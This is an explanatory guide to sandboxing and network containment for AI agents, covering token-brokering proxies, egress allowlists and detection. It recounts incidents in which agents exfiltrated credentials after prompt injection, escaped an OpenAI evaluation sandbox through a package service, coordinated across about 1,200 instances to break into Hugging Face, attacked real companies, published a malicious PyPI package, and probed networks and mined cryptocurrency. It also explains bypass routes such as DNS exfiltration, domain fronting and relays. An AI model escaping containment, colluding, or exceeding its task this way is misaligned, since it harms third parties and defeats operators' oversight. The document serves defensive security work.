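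Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes how the company keeps access tokens away from agents in its sandboxes. When an agent sends a request to an organisation's code repository, the request leaves the sandbox without a token. A proxy intercepts the request, recognises the destination, adds the token and forwards it. The repository's reply goes back to the agent, which never receives the token and doesn't need to be told about the proxy. The proxy can also identify each sandbox and use a different token for each one.

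Cloudflare compares its proxy with two simpler methods. Storing a token in the sandbox is easiest to set up, but anyone who compromises the agent can steal it. The agent can instead hold a token that proves only its identity and exchange it for an access token that soon expires. This gives a thief less time to use a stolen access token, but many services don't support the exchange. Cloudflare sells the proxy and reports no security tests of it, though keeping the token out of the sandbox has the same advantage without Cloudflare's product.

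Brokering would have stopped several of the thefts described earlier. The Nx malware would have found no access tokens in the environment variables, and JAW's attack on Google's GitHub action would have found no credentials in another process. An attacker who hijacks the agent also can't steal the token and use it from another machine after the session ends. This protection requires the operator to remove every other copy of the token from the agent's reach and to block access to any service that would issue a new one, such as the cloud metadata service that Unit 42 exploited.

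A compromised agent can still use the access the proxy provides. If the token can read every company repository, the agent can list the repositories through the proxy and then read them one by one. The proxy becomes a confused deputy because it adds the operator's authority to requests the attacker chose.

The proxy therefore has to check the request as well as the destination. One of Cloudflare's examples allows only GET requests, the standard web requests for information, and logs and refuses the rest. This would prevent most changes, but a hijacked agent could still explore, because enumeration usually consists of requests for information. A better rule for limiting discovery would allow GET requests only for the repository involved in the current task.

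In another of Cloudflare's examples, the proxy directs each agent's requests for stored files to that agent's own folder by putting the sandbox's ID in front of the path. If the proxy also rejects paths that lead back out of the folder, an agent cannot reach another sandbox's files even if it knows their names.

The operator can also end brokered access by changing the proxy's rules, without replacing the token. Miller and colleagues describe the same technique for capabilities, in which one program gives another access through an intermediary that the first program can later switch off. Because an agent with brokered access has no legitimate reason to use a credential it finds, any use of a decoy credential is a useful warning of compromise.

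For the debugging agent, the operator could keep the cloud role's credentials in the proxy and have the proxy approve only requests for the web shop's log group. The role itself should have the same limit. If the role can list the whole account, a fault in the proxy or an overly broad rule could let a hijacked agent get the full list without seeing a credential.

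## Limiting what an agent can reach on the network

A cloud role limits what AWS returns to the debugging agent, but it doesn't limit which machines the agent can contact. A command the agent runs could still connect to an attacker's server, or to a payroll database on the company's network. Operators usually prevent this with an allowlist of the few destinations the agent's work requires, an approach called default-deny egress.

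### Outside destinations and internal ones

Blocking the public internet and blocking internal addresses are separate controls. Suppose a company's only firewall stands between its network and the internet, and blocks everything. A hijacked agent inside the network can't send files to an attacker or fetch new instructions. But traffic between two internal machines never crosses that firewall, so the agent can still find out which machines respond and try to move to them. If the agent instead runs in a rented cloud sandbox with open internet access and no connection to the company's network, it can't probe the company's machines, but it can send out every file the operator copied into the sandbox.

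An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why operators block agents from connecting to outside addresses. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude read the cloud credentials on the machine and sent them to an outside address. The instructions came from the user, so the model had little basis for flagging them as malicious. Anthropic concludes that only limits on outbound connections and file access would have stopped the theft. It reports no runs with those limits in place, but an agent can't send credentials over a blocked connection.

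Internal addresses need their own blocking rule. Unit 42's researchers reached a private server through the news tool in their investment assistant. A news reader may need much of the public internet, so a short allowlist could make it useless. But it never needs an address inside the company, so the operator could block all of those without affecting its access to news.

Machines on company networks mostly use addresses from ranges reserved for private use, such as those that begin with 10. An operator should also consider loopback addresses, which lead back to the machine the program is running on, and link-local addresses, which work only on the immediate network. Cloud metadata services, which can hand out credentials, usually have the link-local address 169.254.169.254. An operator should block this address even if the agent's server has no other machines on its network to attack.

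### The path of one connection

Suppose the debugging agent runs a command that downloads a software package from a public registry. Outside a sandbox, the command would use the domain name system (DNS) to translate the registry's name into a numeric address, then connect to that address.

Claude Code's sandbox changes both steps. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command on Linux runs in its own network namespace, a private network environment maintained by the kernel, with no connection to any network. The command can send its request only through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the registry's name against the allowlist, looks up and checks its address, and makes the connection. The traffic then passes through any firewall on the host or the company's network before it reaches the registry.

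| Point on the path | Information available there | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The text of the command, before it runs | The whole command |
| Sandbox | Which process wants to connect, and how | Every route except the one to the proxy |
| Proxy | The name and port of the destination | Names outside the allowlist |
| Name lookup | The name and the address it leads to | Names that lead to internal addresses |
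| Firewall | Numeric addresses and ports | Whole ranges of addresses |
| Destination | The full request and any credentials in it | Requests without proper authorisation |

The firewall usually can't identify which command behind the proxy started a connection, but it keeps working if the sandbox fails. The destination receives the whole request but little information about where it came from. Anthropic notes that its own servers can't distinguish a request by one of its sandboxed agents from any other client's.

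Some programs can't use the proxy. Most database drivers open their own connections, so they fail inside Claude Code's sandbox even if the database is on the allowlist. Ping, a common way to test whether a machine responds, fails too. These failures hinder a hijacked agent trying to map the network, but they also make it harder for a debugging agent to test connections.

### Name lookup as a leftover channel

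An operator who blocks an agent's connections may still leave DNS lookups open. When a program looks up a name, the local DNS server passes the query along until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that server and see the names that other machines look up under it. A hijacked agent could put stolen data into such a name, and the lookup would deliver it even if the firewall refused every connection. Each lookup can carry only a little data, but that is enough for a password.

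Lookups also help an agent discover systems, because a company's DNS server will often confirm whether a guessed name exists and return its address. An agent could learn that a payroll server exists without connecting to it.

The safest arrangement is for the sandboxed program to make no DNS lookups itself. In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, a program that tries gets an error, and the proxy looks up only names that have already passed the allowlist. If the proxy looked up a name before checking it, any stolen data encoded in the name would reach the attacker even if the proxy then refused the connection. An operator who can't send all traffic through a proxy can instead provide a DNS server that answers only for permitted domains.

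### Permitted names that lead to internal addresses

The owner of a domain can point its name at any IP address, including one inside someone else's network. A proxy that checks only names might then connect the agent to a machine that the operator meant to keep out of reach.

Claude Code's proxy blocks connections to a permitted hostname if it resolves only to local addresses, which include loopback addresses and the cloud metadata service. Anthropic added this check in version 2.1.284, and earlier versions connected to whatever address the lookup returned. The proxy still connects if a permitted hostname resolves to a private address range, so agents can use a company's internal package server. It also skips the check if a command uses an IP address instead of a hostname, or if a corporate proxy does the lookup.

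OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a stricter rule for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex's optional network proxy refuses connections to loopback, link-local and private addresses, even if the name is on the allowlist. The user has to add an exception for each local destination or deliberately allow them all. This limits discovery better because a broad allowlist entry can't expose an internal server by accident.

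The domain's owner can also change the domain's address after the proxy checks it but before the proxy connects, an attack called DNS rebinding. OpenAI acknowledges that its check only reduces this risk, because eliminating it would require the proxy to connect to exactly the address it checked. It advises operators who expect hostile DNS to add controls at a lower layer, such as a firewall that blocks connections to private address ranges regardless of the domain name.

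### What a domain filter misses

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS addresses. A filtering proxy gets the site's name from the program's request and then forwards the encrypted traffic. It can also identify the port and measure roughly how much data passes through, but it cannot identify the page or account, or read the contents.

An attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, stole files by sending them to a permitted destination. The agent's allowlist included Anthropic's programming interface (API), because Cowork can't work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic now suggests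 treating each allowlist entry as permission for everything the site can do, because an attacker can use permitted services as relays.

An example allowlist from Docker, which makes software for running containers, includes both Anthropic's API and GitHub. Anthropic warns that an entry as broad as GitHub's main domain can let data out. Docker's default list includes even broader entries, such as one that allows every address under googleapis.com. Docker notes that this entry covers many services besides AI and advises users to remove entries they don't need.

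A program may also get around the proxy by naming a permitted site to it and then requesting a different site, hosted by the same provider, inside the encrypted connection. This technique, called domain fronting, works only if the provider's servers accept the mismatch. Anthropic lists it as a possible way past Claude Code's proxy.

A proxy can examine requests if it decrypts and re-encrypts them, which requires programs in the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate. Anthropic fixed the Cowork flaw this way. The new proxy passes requests to the API only if they carry a session token belonging to that user's virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. A decrypting proxy can also allow only requests that retrieve information, as in Cloudflare's example. In 2025 Willison described a similar setting in the cloud version of Codex. The setting prevents ordinary uploads, but a program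 can still hide data in the URLs it requests.

A proxy that decrypts traffic is more complicated, and the operator has to trust it with everything that passes through. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, but that the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed.

### Separating workloads

Segmentation divides a network so that each workload (a group of programs that do one job) can contact only the other workloads it needs. The debugging agent's machine might have access to the web shop's servers but not the payroll system's. Operators set these rules in firewalls or in the software that manages their containers. Because the rules apply outside the sandbox, they still limit an agent that escapes from it.

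Diagnosing some faults requires a connection that the operator would rather not permit. If the web shop can't connect to its database, for example, someone has to test that connection. The operator could open a route from the agent to the database, but it would be safer to give the agent a narrow tool that has the shop's own server run the test and returns only the result.

Workloads can also affect each other without a network connection. Docker's sandboxes can share a store of skills, which are instructions and scripts for agents. If one sandbox can write to the store, an agent there can change the instructions or scripts that an agent in another sandbox later uses.

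InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) recommends that sensitive services authenticate and authorise requests themselves, even those from a trusted development environment. Services still need these checks on a segmented network, because a permitted machine can send requests that should not be trusted.

### How hard each limit is to bypass

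Two products described as blocking a connection may differ greatly in how easily a program could get around the block. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, proposes a scale for comparing them. It scores each of seven layers of defence, including the network, from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for how finely the operator can adjust it. Most of the examples below come from TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder.

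| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | An open network |
| 1 | The program can ignore the limit | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Other software enforces the limit, and an operator can reconfigure it | A proxy that is the only permitted way out |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit and the program can't undo it | A network namespace |
| 4 | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | A machine with no network device |

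A strong sandbox can have a weaker network boundary. E2B, a service that runs agents in virtual machines, scores 4 for isolating the agent from the host but 2 for its network. georgebuilds thinks the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, and calls it a false sense of security.

Claude Code scores 3 for its network, but it combines several kinds of enforcement. Environment variables point programs to the proxy, which would be a weak control on its own. This works because the kernel blocks every other route. The proxy then filters destinations, and this filtering is only as reliable as the proxy's software and settings.

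A more serious weakness for anyone concerned with discovery is that the scale gives each product one strength score for its whole network boundary. georgebuilds lists data theft and lateral movement as separate threats, and puts network scans and requests to metadata services under lateral movement, but readers can't tell from a 3 whether the sandbox refuses private addresses. georgebuilds also marks the scores as awaiting community review, and TechRadar notes that nearly all of them come from documentation, not tests.

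A high score also doesn't make the permitted connections safe. OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox that the company used to evaluate them. The TechRadar piece estimates the sandbox's network score at 2 and attributes the escape to the weakness of that kind of boundary. According to InfoQ, however, the models escaped through a flaw in a package proxy on the sandbox's allowlist. A kernel-enforced sandbox that permitted the same proxy would have had the same vulnerability.

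### GitLab's sandbox

GitLab, a platform for storing, testing and releasing code, also runs agents on its customers' projects, and its *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes how it confines them. A machine called a runner carries out an agent's automated job, which GitLab calls a flow, in a container. If the container includes Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, the open-source package behind Claude Code's sandbox, GitLab uses the package to sandbox the flow.

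By default, a sandboxed flow can contact only four kinds of destination:

- localhost, the loopback name
- host.docker.internal, the name a container uses for the machine it runs on
- the customer's GitLab site
- the GitLab service that coordinates flows

Operators can't remove any of these. The defaults therefore block nearly all of the public internet but allow two hostnames that may give access to services on the runner. An operator would be wise to keep anything sensitive off the runner.

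GitLab has an optional list that adds about 170 domains to those an agent can reach, mostly package registries and development tools. The list is off by default, and GitLab warns that data could leave through these sites. One entry allows every storage bucket under a main address of Amazon's S3 service, and an attacker can easily open an account there. A team that installs only Python packages would be safer allowing just the few extra domains it needs.

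Projects can add domains in a configuration file in their own repository, unless an administrator forbids it. Because the agent works on that repository, a hijacked agent might propose a change that loosens its own limits. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* notes that branch protection and merge approvals guard the file. Whoever approves the agent's code therefore also has to check for changes to its network policy.

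The limits on reading files are much looser than those on the network. A flow can write only to its working directory and the temporary folder, but it can read anything the container's ordinary file permissions allow, except the folder for SSH login keys, which GitLab blocks. GitLab also withholds environment variables that the flow doesn't need, but the operator has to keep other secrets out of the container.

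The sandbox also needs operating-system privileges that some runners don't grant. If the runtime is missing or can't create the sandbox, GitLab by default runs the flow anyway and puts a warning in the job's log. The network rules then don't apply, and the agent can contact anything the runner can. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* says that sandboxing, along with limits on scope and tools, breaks up the three preconditions for data theft that Willison identified. A flow running without the sandbox lacks that protection, and an operator who doesn't read the log may not know.

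GitLab has since added an option for administrators to require the sandbox, so that a job fails if the sandbox is unavailable. However, GitLab checks only for a command with the runtime's name. A project that supplies its own container image or setup script controls what that command does, and GitLab acknowledges that it can't guarantee isolation there. For jobs that may run unsandboxed, it recommends a firewall on the runner or a NetworkPolicy (a segmentation rule in the container manager Kubernetes), either of which would work whether or not the sandbox started.

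### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

The table compares Claude Code's defaults, as documented in October 2026, with Codex's defaults on a user's own computer, as documented in June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on at first? | No | Yes |
| Which sites can sandboxed commands contact? | None until the user approves them | None, because network access is off |
| What if the user turns on network access? | Not applicable, since the user approves sites individually | Commands can contact any site unless the user also turns on the proxy |
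| Can a permitted name lead to a private address? | Yes | Not if the proxy is on, unless the user makes an exception |

Codex is safer by default, but a user can lose most of that protection by changing one setting. Network access and the proxy that filters it are separate options, and someone who turns on only the first gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. When OpenAI runs Codex itself, its policy permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The policy also lets Codex use localhost, but the setting that allows this can open other private addresses too, so a company that copied the policy might weaken its protection against internal probing.

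The cloud version of Codex can download packages and use secrets during setup. Before the agent starts work, it removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects from the internet. This suits tasks whose dependencies the user knows in advance, but not a debugging agent that has to query live systems.

Claude Code relies more on its users' judgement. Once a user turns on the sandbox, Claude Code asks for approval the first time a command tries to reach a new site. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts of all kinds, so a hijacked agent could probably get a plausible site approved. A strict setting blocks unlisted sites without asking. Like GitLab, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start, unless the user or administrator has set it to exit. It may also offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, but administrators can turn that off.

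Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its web fetch tool follows separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access, so a strict allowlist for commands doesn't restrict either. Codex's web search also works while network access for commands is off, but by default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains rather than from live pages. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around everything to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its Sandbox Runtime.

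## How permitted network services extend an agent's reach

An agent can sometimes contact machines that are not on its allowlist by getting a permitted service to forward its requests. OpenAI's models escaped from their evaluation sandbox this way in July 2026.

### Effective reach as a graph

An agent's effective reach is everything it can contact directly or by making a permitted service act for it. An operator can map this reach by drawing a directed graph. Each node is a machine or service, and each arrow is a permitted connection, pointing from the node that opens it to the node that accepts it. A relay is a service that the agent can use to forward its requests.

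Suppose the debugging agent may contact three services.

| Permitted service | Where the service itself can connect | What the agent gains if the service is a relay |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror, which supplies copies of public software | The public internet | A way to send data out and fetch instructions |
| Log service | The stored logs of every application | The payroll system's logs |
| Monitoring dashboard | Every server in the company | A way to probe the payroll server |

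The operator starts with the three permitted services. For each one that is a relay, the operator adds everything it can contact, then does the same for any relays among the additions, until nothing new appears. If the dashboard is the only relay, the agent can reach every server in the company, although the firewall rules list only three permitted destinations.

Operators can usually get the permitted connections from their firewall rules and cloud settings, but they seldom know which services are relays. Some services forward requests by design, as the news tool in Unit 42's investment assistant did. Others do so only because of an undiscovered flaw. It therefore makes sense to calculate the effective reach twice, first with only the known relays and then as if every service were a relay. The difference shows how much the operator is relying on the other services having no such flaws.

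A service can also connect its clients to each other. If one agent can store something in the package mirror and another can read it, the first can send messages to the second even though the firewall blocks every connection between their sandboxes. The graph then needs an arrow from the agent that writes to the agent that reads.

### The chance that at least one service is a relay

Suppose an agent may contact ten services, and each has a 2% chance of being usable as a relay (an illustrative figure, not a measured one). If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one service is usable as a relay is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With 50 services, it would be about 64%. Cutting the list from ten services to five would lower the probability to about 10%, as would keeping all ten and halving the risk from each.

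In practice, the chances are unlikely to be independent. If all ten services run the same software, and that software has a 2% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance of at least one relay is only 2%, but the flaw would turn all ten services into relays. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the chance of a failure and understate the damage it would cause.

If an agent breaks into one service and finds a password that works on the others, it will probably gain several more. The chance of at least one relay is still 18%, because the agent has to break into the first service without that password.

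A more capable model looking for flaws, or a group of agents that share what they learn, also raises the 2% chance for every service at once. If it rises to 10% each, the chance of at least one relay among ten services is 65%.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. For the test, it switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous requests. The agents exceeded their task while trying to get a passing score, though no outsider had hijacked them. Most of their activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

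According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, each agent worked in a container without direct internet access. Agents sometimes had to install software, so they could contact an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, instead of public package registries. The restriction failed because agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to make it connect to the internet for them.

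On 9 July, an agent that had already gained full control of the virtual machine around its container tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the package service.

The agents' main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 10 and 13 July they used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in public, together with flaws in the company's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers, gain administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, and download four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data. Along the way they took over an unprotected application that someone else was running on a hosting service, and used it to forward requests. Their reach therefore grew with each system they took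 over.

The package service also connected agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. By pooling their work, the agents achieved things none could have achieved alone.

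The agents could communicate without exploiting a flaw. METR explains that the minimal permissions required to install packages were enough to post messages, and that the software isn't explicitly designed to keep different users' activity separate.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these. An agent that cannot finish its task as intended has a reason to explore whatever it can reach. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, whereas METR concludes that they were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked.

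The evidence for the agents' behaviour is stronger than the evidence for how the network controls failed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, although they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the account of how the package service failed comes mostly from OpenAI. JFrog's release notes offer some support because, as Willison points out, they credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities in Artifactory, though the agents didn't necessarily use all eight.

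The incident also shows why the risks from different services, or from the same service at different times, are not independent. In late June, agents had gained administrator control of the package service through an earlier flaw. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions and stopped giving new workloads the login credential that many agents had shared. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents were using a separate flaw in the same product. Finding one serious flaw in a service is a reason to expect others, especially when the agents that found it are still searching for more.

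### Anthropic's open test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models reached the internet and then broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

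The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, and neither company knew. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise, at least at first.

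In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It continued even after recognising that the company was real. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude didn't know that company existed. An agent that can publish to a public registry can reach anyone who installs its package, even if it can't connect to their machines.

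Anthropic stresses that its models used an open path, whereas OpenAI's exploited a novel flaw. Mondaq replies in a legal commentary that the harm looks the same to the affected companies. That is true, but the distinction still matters for preventing a repeat.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct internet access | Blocked | Open by mistake |
| Way out | Unknown flaws in a permitted service | An ordinary connection |
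| Would a simple connection test from inside have revealed it? | No | Probably |
| Main remedy | Limit what the service can do and contact | Check the real network before each evaluation |

Anthropic's picture of its network omitted a real connection between its test machines and the internet. OpenAI knew that its agents could contact the package service but underestimated what they could make it do. Patching software would not have removed Anthropic's unnoticed connection, and more careful configuration would not have removed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service.

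### Would a better sandbox have held?

Commentators disagree about what the escape from OpenAI's sandbox shows. Some blame the way the company built the sandbox. The chief executive of Coder argues in TechRadar that the incident would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured one, although he acknowledges that he could not assess most of the set-up from public information. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need a package service that could fetch software, because they could have asked a person or another agent to put the packages in a read-only location.

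GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) treats every permitted service as part of the sandbox's boundary. An agent that takes over a service on its allowlist can also use that service's connections. GitLab says the same problem affects any system that runs untrusted code behind an allowlist, including the machines that build and test ordinary software.

These positions are closer than they sound, because a sandbox that gave its agents no exploitable services would satisfy both. For installing packages, Keirstead's design seems better than the one OpenAI used, because a read-only folder can't forward a request or store a message from another agent. If an agent fetches the packages, however, it could also act as a relay, because it has to read requests from the agent the operator is trying to contain.

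A private package registry falls between these designs. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* recommends copying only the necessary packages into one and accepting the inconvenience of maintaining it. Artifactory, the product that failed at OpenAI, is one of the two registry products it suggests. Which product is used matters less than whether the registry can connect to the internet. OpenHands also recommends a firewall that drops traffic to unlisted addresses, but this would contain an agent that had taken over the registry only if the firewall also restricted the registry's traffic.

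Many agents need more than a folder of files prepared in advance. The debugging agent, for example, has to query live logs through a service that somebody must run. GitLab's view is therefore the more useful guide for most operators, though the critics are probably right that OpenAI could have avoided this particular risk. Coder, GitLab and OpenHands all sell products for building or running software with agents, so none is a neutral judge of how much better a sandbox could be.

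### Limiting what a permitted service can do

The operator can restrict the service's outbound connections. GitLab recommends that a package service be able to contact only the registries it serves. An agent might still exploit a flaw to use the service as a relay, but it could reach only those registries instead of the whole internet. A firewall outside the service has to enforce this, because an agent that takes control of the service can change its settings. The service should also be unable to upload anything, since the PyPI incident shows how much an agent can do with a public registry that accepts its packages.

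Exposing only the functions that clients need makes the service less likely to become a relay. GitLab notes that a program installing packages only downloads files. It doesn't need to use the service's administrative functions, change its settings or renew its credentials, so the operator can block all of these. OpenAI's repairs in early July included blocking the functions with known flaws and restricting the types of request that agents could make, but agents still found another way through. A rule that permits only downloads would have blocked more of the service, but it would still have failed if the remaining flaw was in the download function.

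Neither remedy would have stopped the agents from communicating, because posting messages required only ordinary permissions. OpenAI could have prevented this by giving each agent its own copy of the service or a read-only store.

The operator also needs to test what the agent can reach from inside its environment. A simple test is to try connecting to outside addresses and to internal machines that should be off limits. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal its error sooner. To find flaws like those at OpenAI, a tester has to attack the permitted services themselves, preferably with a model at least as capable as the one the sandbox is meant to hold. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models for this, and plans to run them continuously because networks change and people introduce gaps by accident. Such tests can find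 relays but can't prove that none remain.

OpenAI has removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. If each layer had an independent 2% chance of failing, both would fail only 0.04% of the time. But if both layers permit the same package service, an agent that exploits a flaw in that service can get past both. In that case, the extra layer helps only if it also limits where the service can connect, which OpenAI says its new controls are designed to do.

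### The Five Eyes guidance

Government agencies had given related advice before either company's disclosure. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It draws on expert judgement and invented scenarios rather than experiments.

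The guidance recommends giving each agent only the privileges its task requires and checking permission at every request, not just when the system starts. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, because attackers can steal credentials that several agents share. At OpenAI, many agents used the same credential for the package service. Separate credentials would have made it easier to trace and cut off individual agents, but they would not have fixed the flaws in the service or, by themselves, stopped agents from leaving messages there.

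The agencies warn that poor separation between agents' environments lets a compromise spread from one to the next. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a scheduling component that a customer-support agent uses, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains. To follow this advice, OpenAI would have had to separate the shared services as well as the containers, because more than a thousand supposedly isolated agents were using the same package service.

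The guidance focuses less on what an agent gains by taking over a service. In its confused deputy example, an attacker compromises a minor tool and uses it to exploit a procurement agent's privileges. At OpenAI, the agents instead exploited a tool that had greater network access than they did. The agencies' general advice on isolation covers that case, but they don't specifically tell operators to restrict outbound connections from the services their agents use. An operator who follows the guidance should also apply GitLab's restrictions to those services.

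The agencies also recommend regularly testing whether agents can bypass safeguards, including barriers to communication. A test of the debugging agent should check whether it can reach the payroll server, either directly or through the monitoring dashboard. The operator should repeat the test after any change to the dashboard's connections, even if the agent's allowlist stays the same.

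## Detecting discovery that restrictions do not prevent

Even with a narrow cloud role and a short allowlist, a hijacked debugging agent can search the logs it is allowed to read and try requests that the restrictions refuse. The operator can detect some of this exploration, and the restrictions make detection easier.

Removing permissions that an agent's job doesn't need can also make discovery easier to detect. If the agent's role can list every log group in the cloud account, a hijacked agent's request for the list succeeds and looks routine. Without that permission, the request leaves an access-denied record, which an agent that keeps to its task should rarely cause. A refused connection to the payroll server is useful evidence for the same reason.

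### How often an alarm is genuine

Suppose a share *c* of runs are compromised, a compromised run triggers an alarm with probability *d*, and an ordinary run triggers one with probability *f*. Then:

share of alarms that are genuine = c·d / [c·d + (1 − c)·f]

Suppose 10 of the debugging agent's 10,000 runs are compromised, and 8 of those 10 trigger a refusal. If the restrictions fit the work so badly that 5% of ordinary runs also trigger one, security staff get about 508 alarms, 8 of them genuine. If the operator adjusts the permissions until only 0.1% of ordinary runs trigger a refusal, staff get 18 alarms, 8 of them still genuine. They can investigate 18 alarms properly, but would probably start closing alarms unread if they got 508.

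The table also covers decoys, which are fake resources that no legitimate task uses. The trigger rates are assumptions. The last column uses the rate from Anthropic's review of its cyber evaluations, in which models broke into real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs.

| Alarm | Compromised runs that trigger it | Ordinary runs that trigger it | Genuine alarms if 1 run in 1,000 is compromised | Genuine alarms at Anthropic's rate |
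|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, badly fitted restrictions | 80% | 5% | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| Refusal, well-fitted restrictions | 80% | 0.1% | 44% | 3% |
| Use of a decoy | 50% | 0.01% | 83% | 18% |

Narrow access improves detection only if the agent keeps the permissions its ordinary tasks need. If an operator removes those permissions, ordinary work will trigger more refusals and alarms will become less reliable.

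False alarms also add up over a run. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites research by the identity-security company BeyondTrust in which coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in response to 132,000 requests, or about ten per request. If each command had a 0.5% chance of being refused for a harmless reason, about 5% of ten-command runs would trigger a false alarm. To reduce that to 0.1%, the operator would have to cut the chance per command to 0.01%, for example by fixing a program that tries to list resources whenever it starts.

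### The firewall alerts about ROME

Researchers affiliated with Alibaba discovered from firewall alerts that an agent they were training, called ROME, had been probing their network. They were training it partly by reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts at tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe or access internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

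The team first suspected a misconfigured outbound rule or an intruder. When the violations recurred across several runs, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the team found the calls that caused it in the model's logs. The agent had not been instructed to make these calls, and none of its tasks required them. In one case it opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a tunnel is started from inside the network and lets an outside machine send commands back in. The agent also used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

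The match between firewall and training records is good evidence that the agent was responsible. But the paper doesn't give the number of alerts, the share that were false, or how long the activity went on before the first alert. The alerts also identified only the servers. An operator who records which agent opened each connection could skip most of the investigation needed to identify the agent.

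In response, the researchers sorted the unsafe behaviour into three categories: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. They built training tasks with hidden hazards, such as a coding job in which altering protected system files looks like a shortcut, and paired them with examples of safe behaviour for later training. This training may make a model less likely to probe its surroundings, but an operator would still need the firewall to detect any probing that still occurs.

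### Monitoring sequences of calls

Some discovery uses only permitted calls, so it causes no refusals for a monitor to notice. The monitor can look for suspicious combinations of calls instead. For example, a debugging agent might reasonably read an error, look up the server's settings and check one role's permissions. If it looks up twenty roles and then opens a file of credentials, each call may be allowed, but the sequence has little to do with the error.

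The monitor can compare a run with hand-written rules or with earlier runs, as Agent-Sentry does. Agent-Sentry's rule-based version had a 93.2% detection rate and a 12.9% false-alarm rate on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. At those rates, if one run in 1,000 were compromised, only about one alarm in 140 would be genuine. With Agent-Sentry's best results, which come from its developers' own benchmark, about one in 38 would be genuine.

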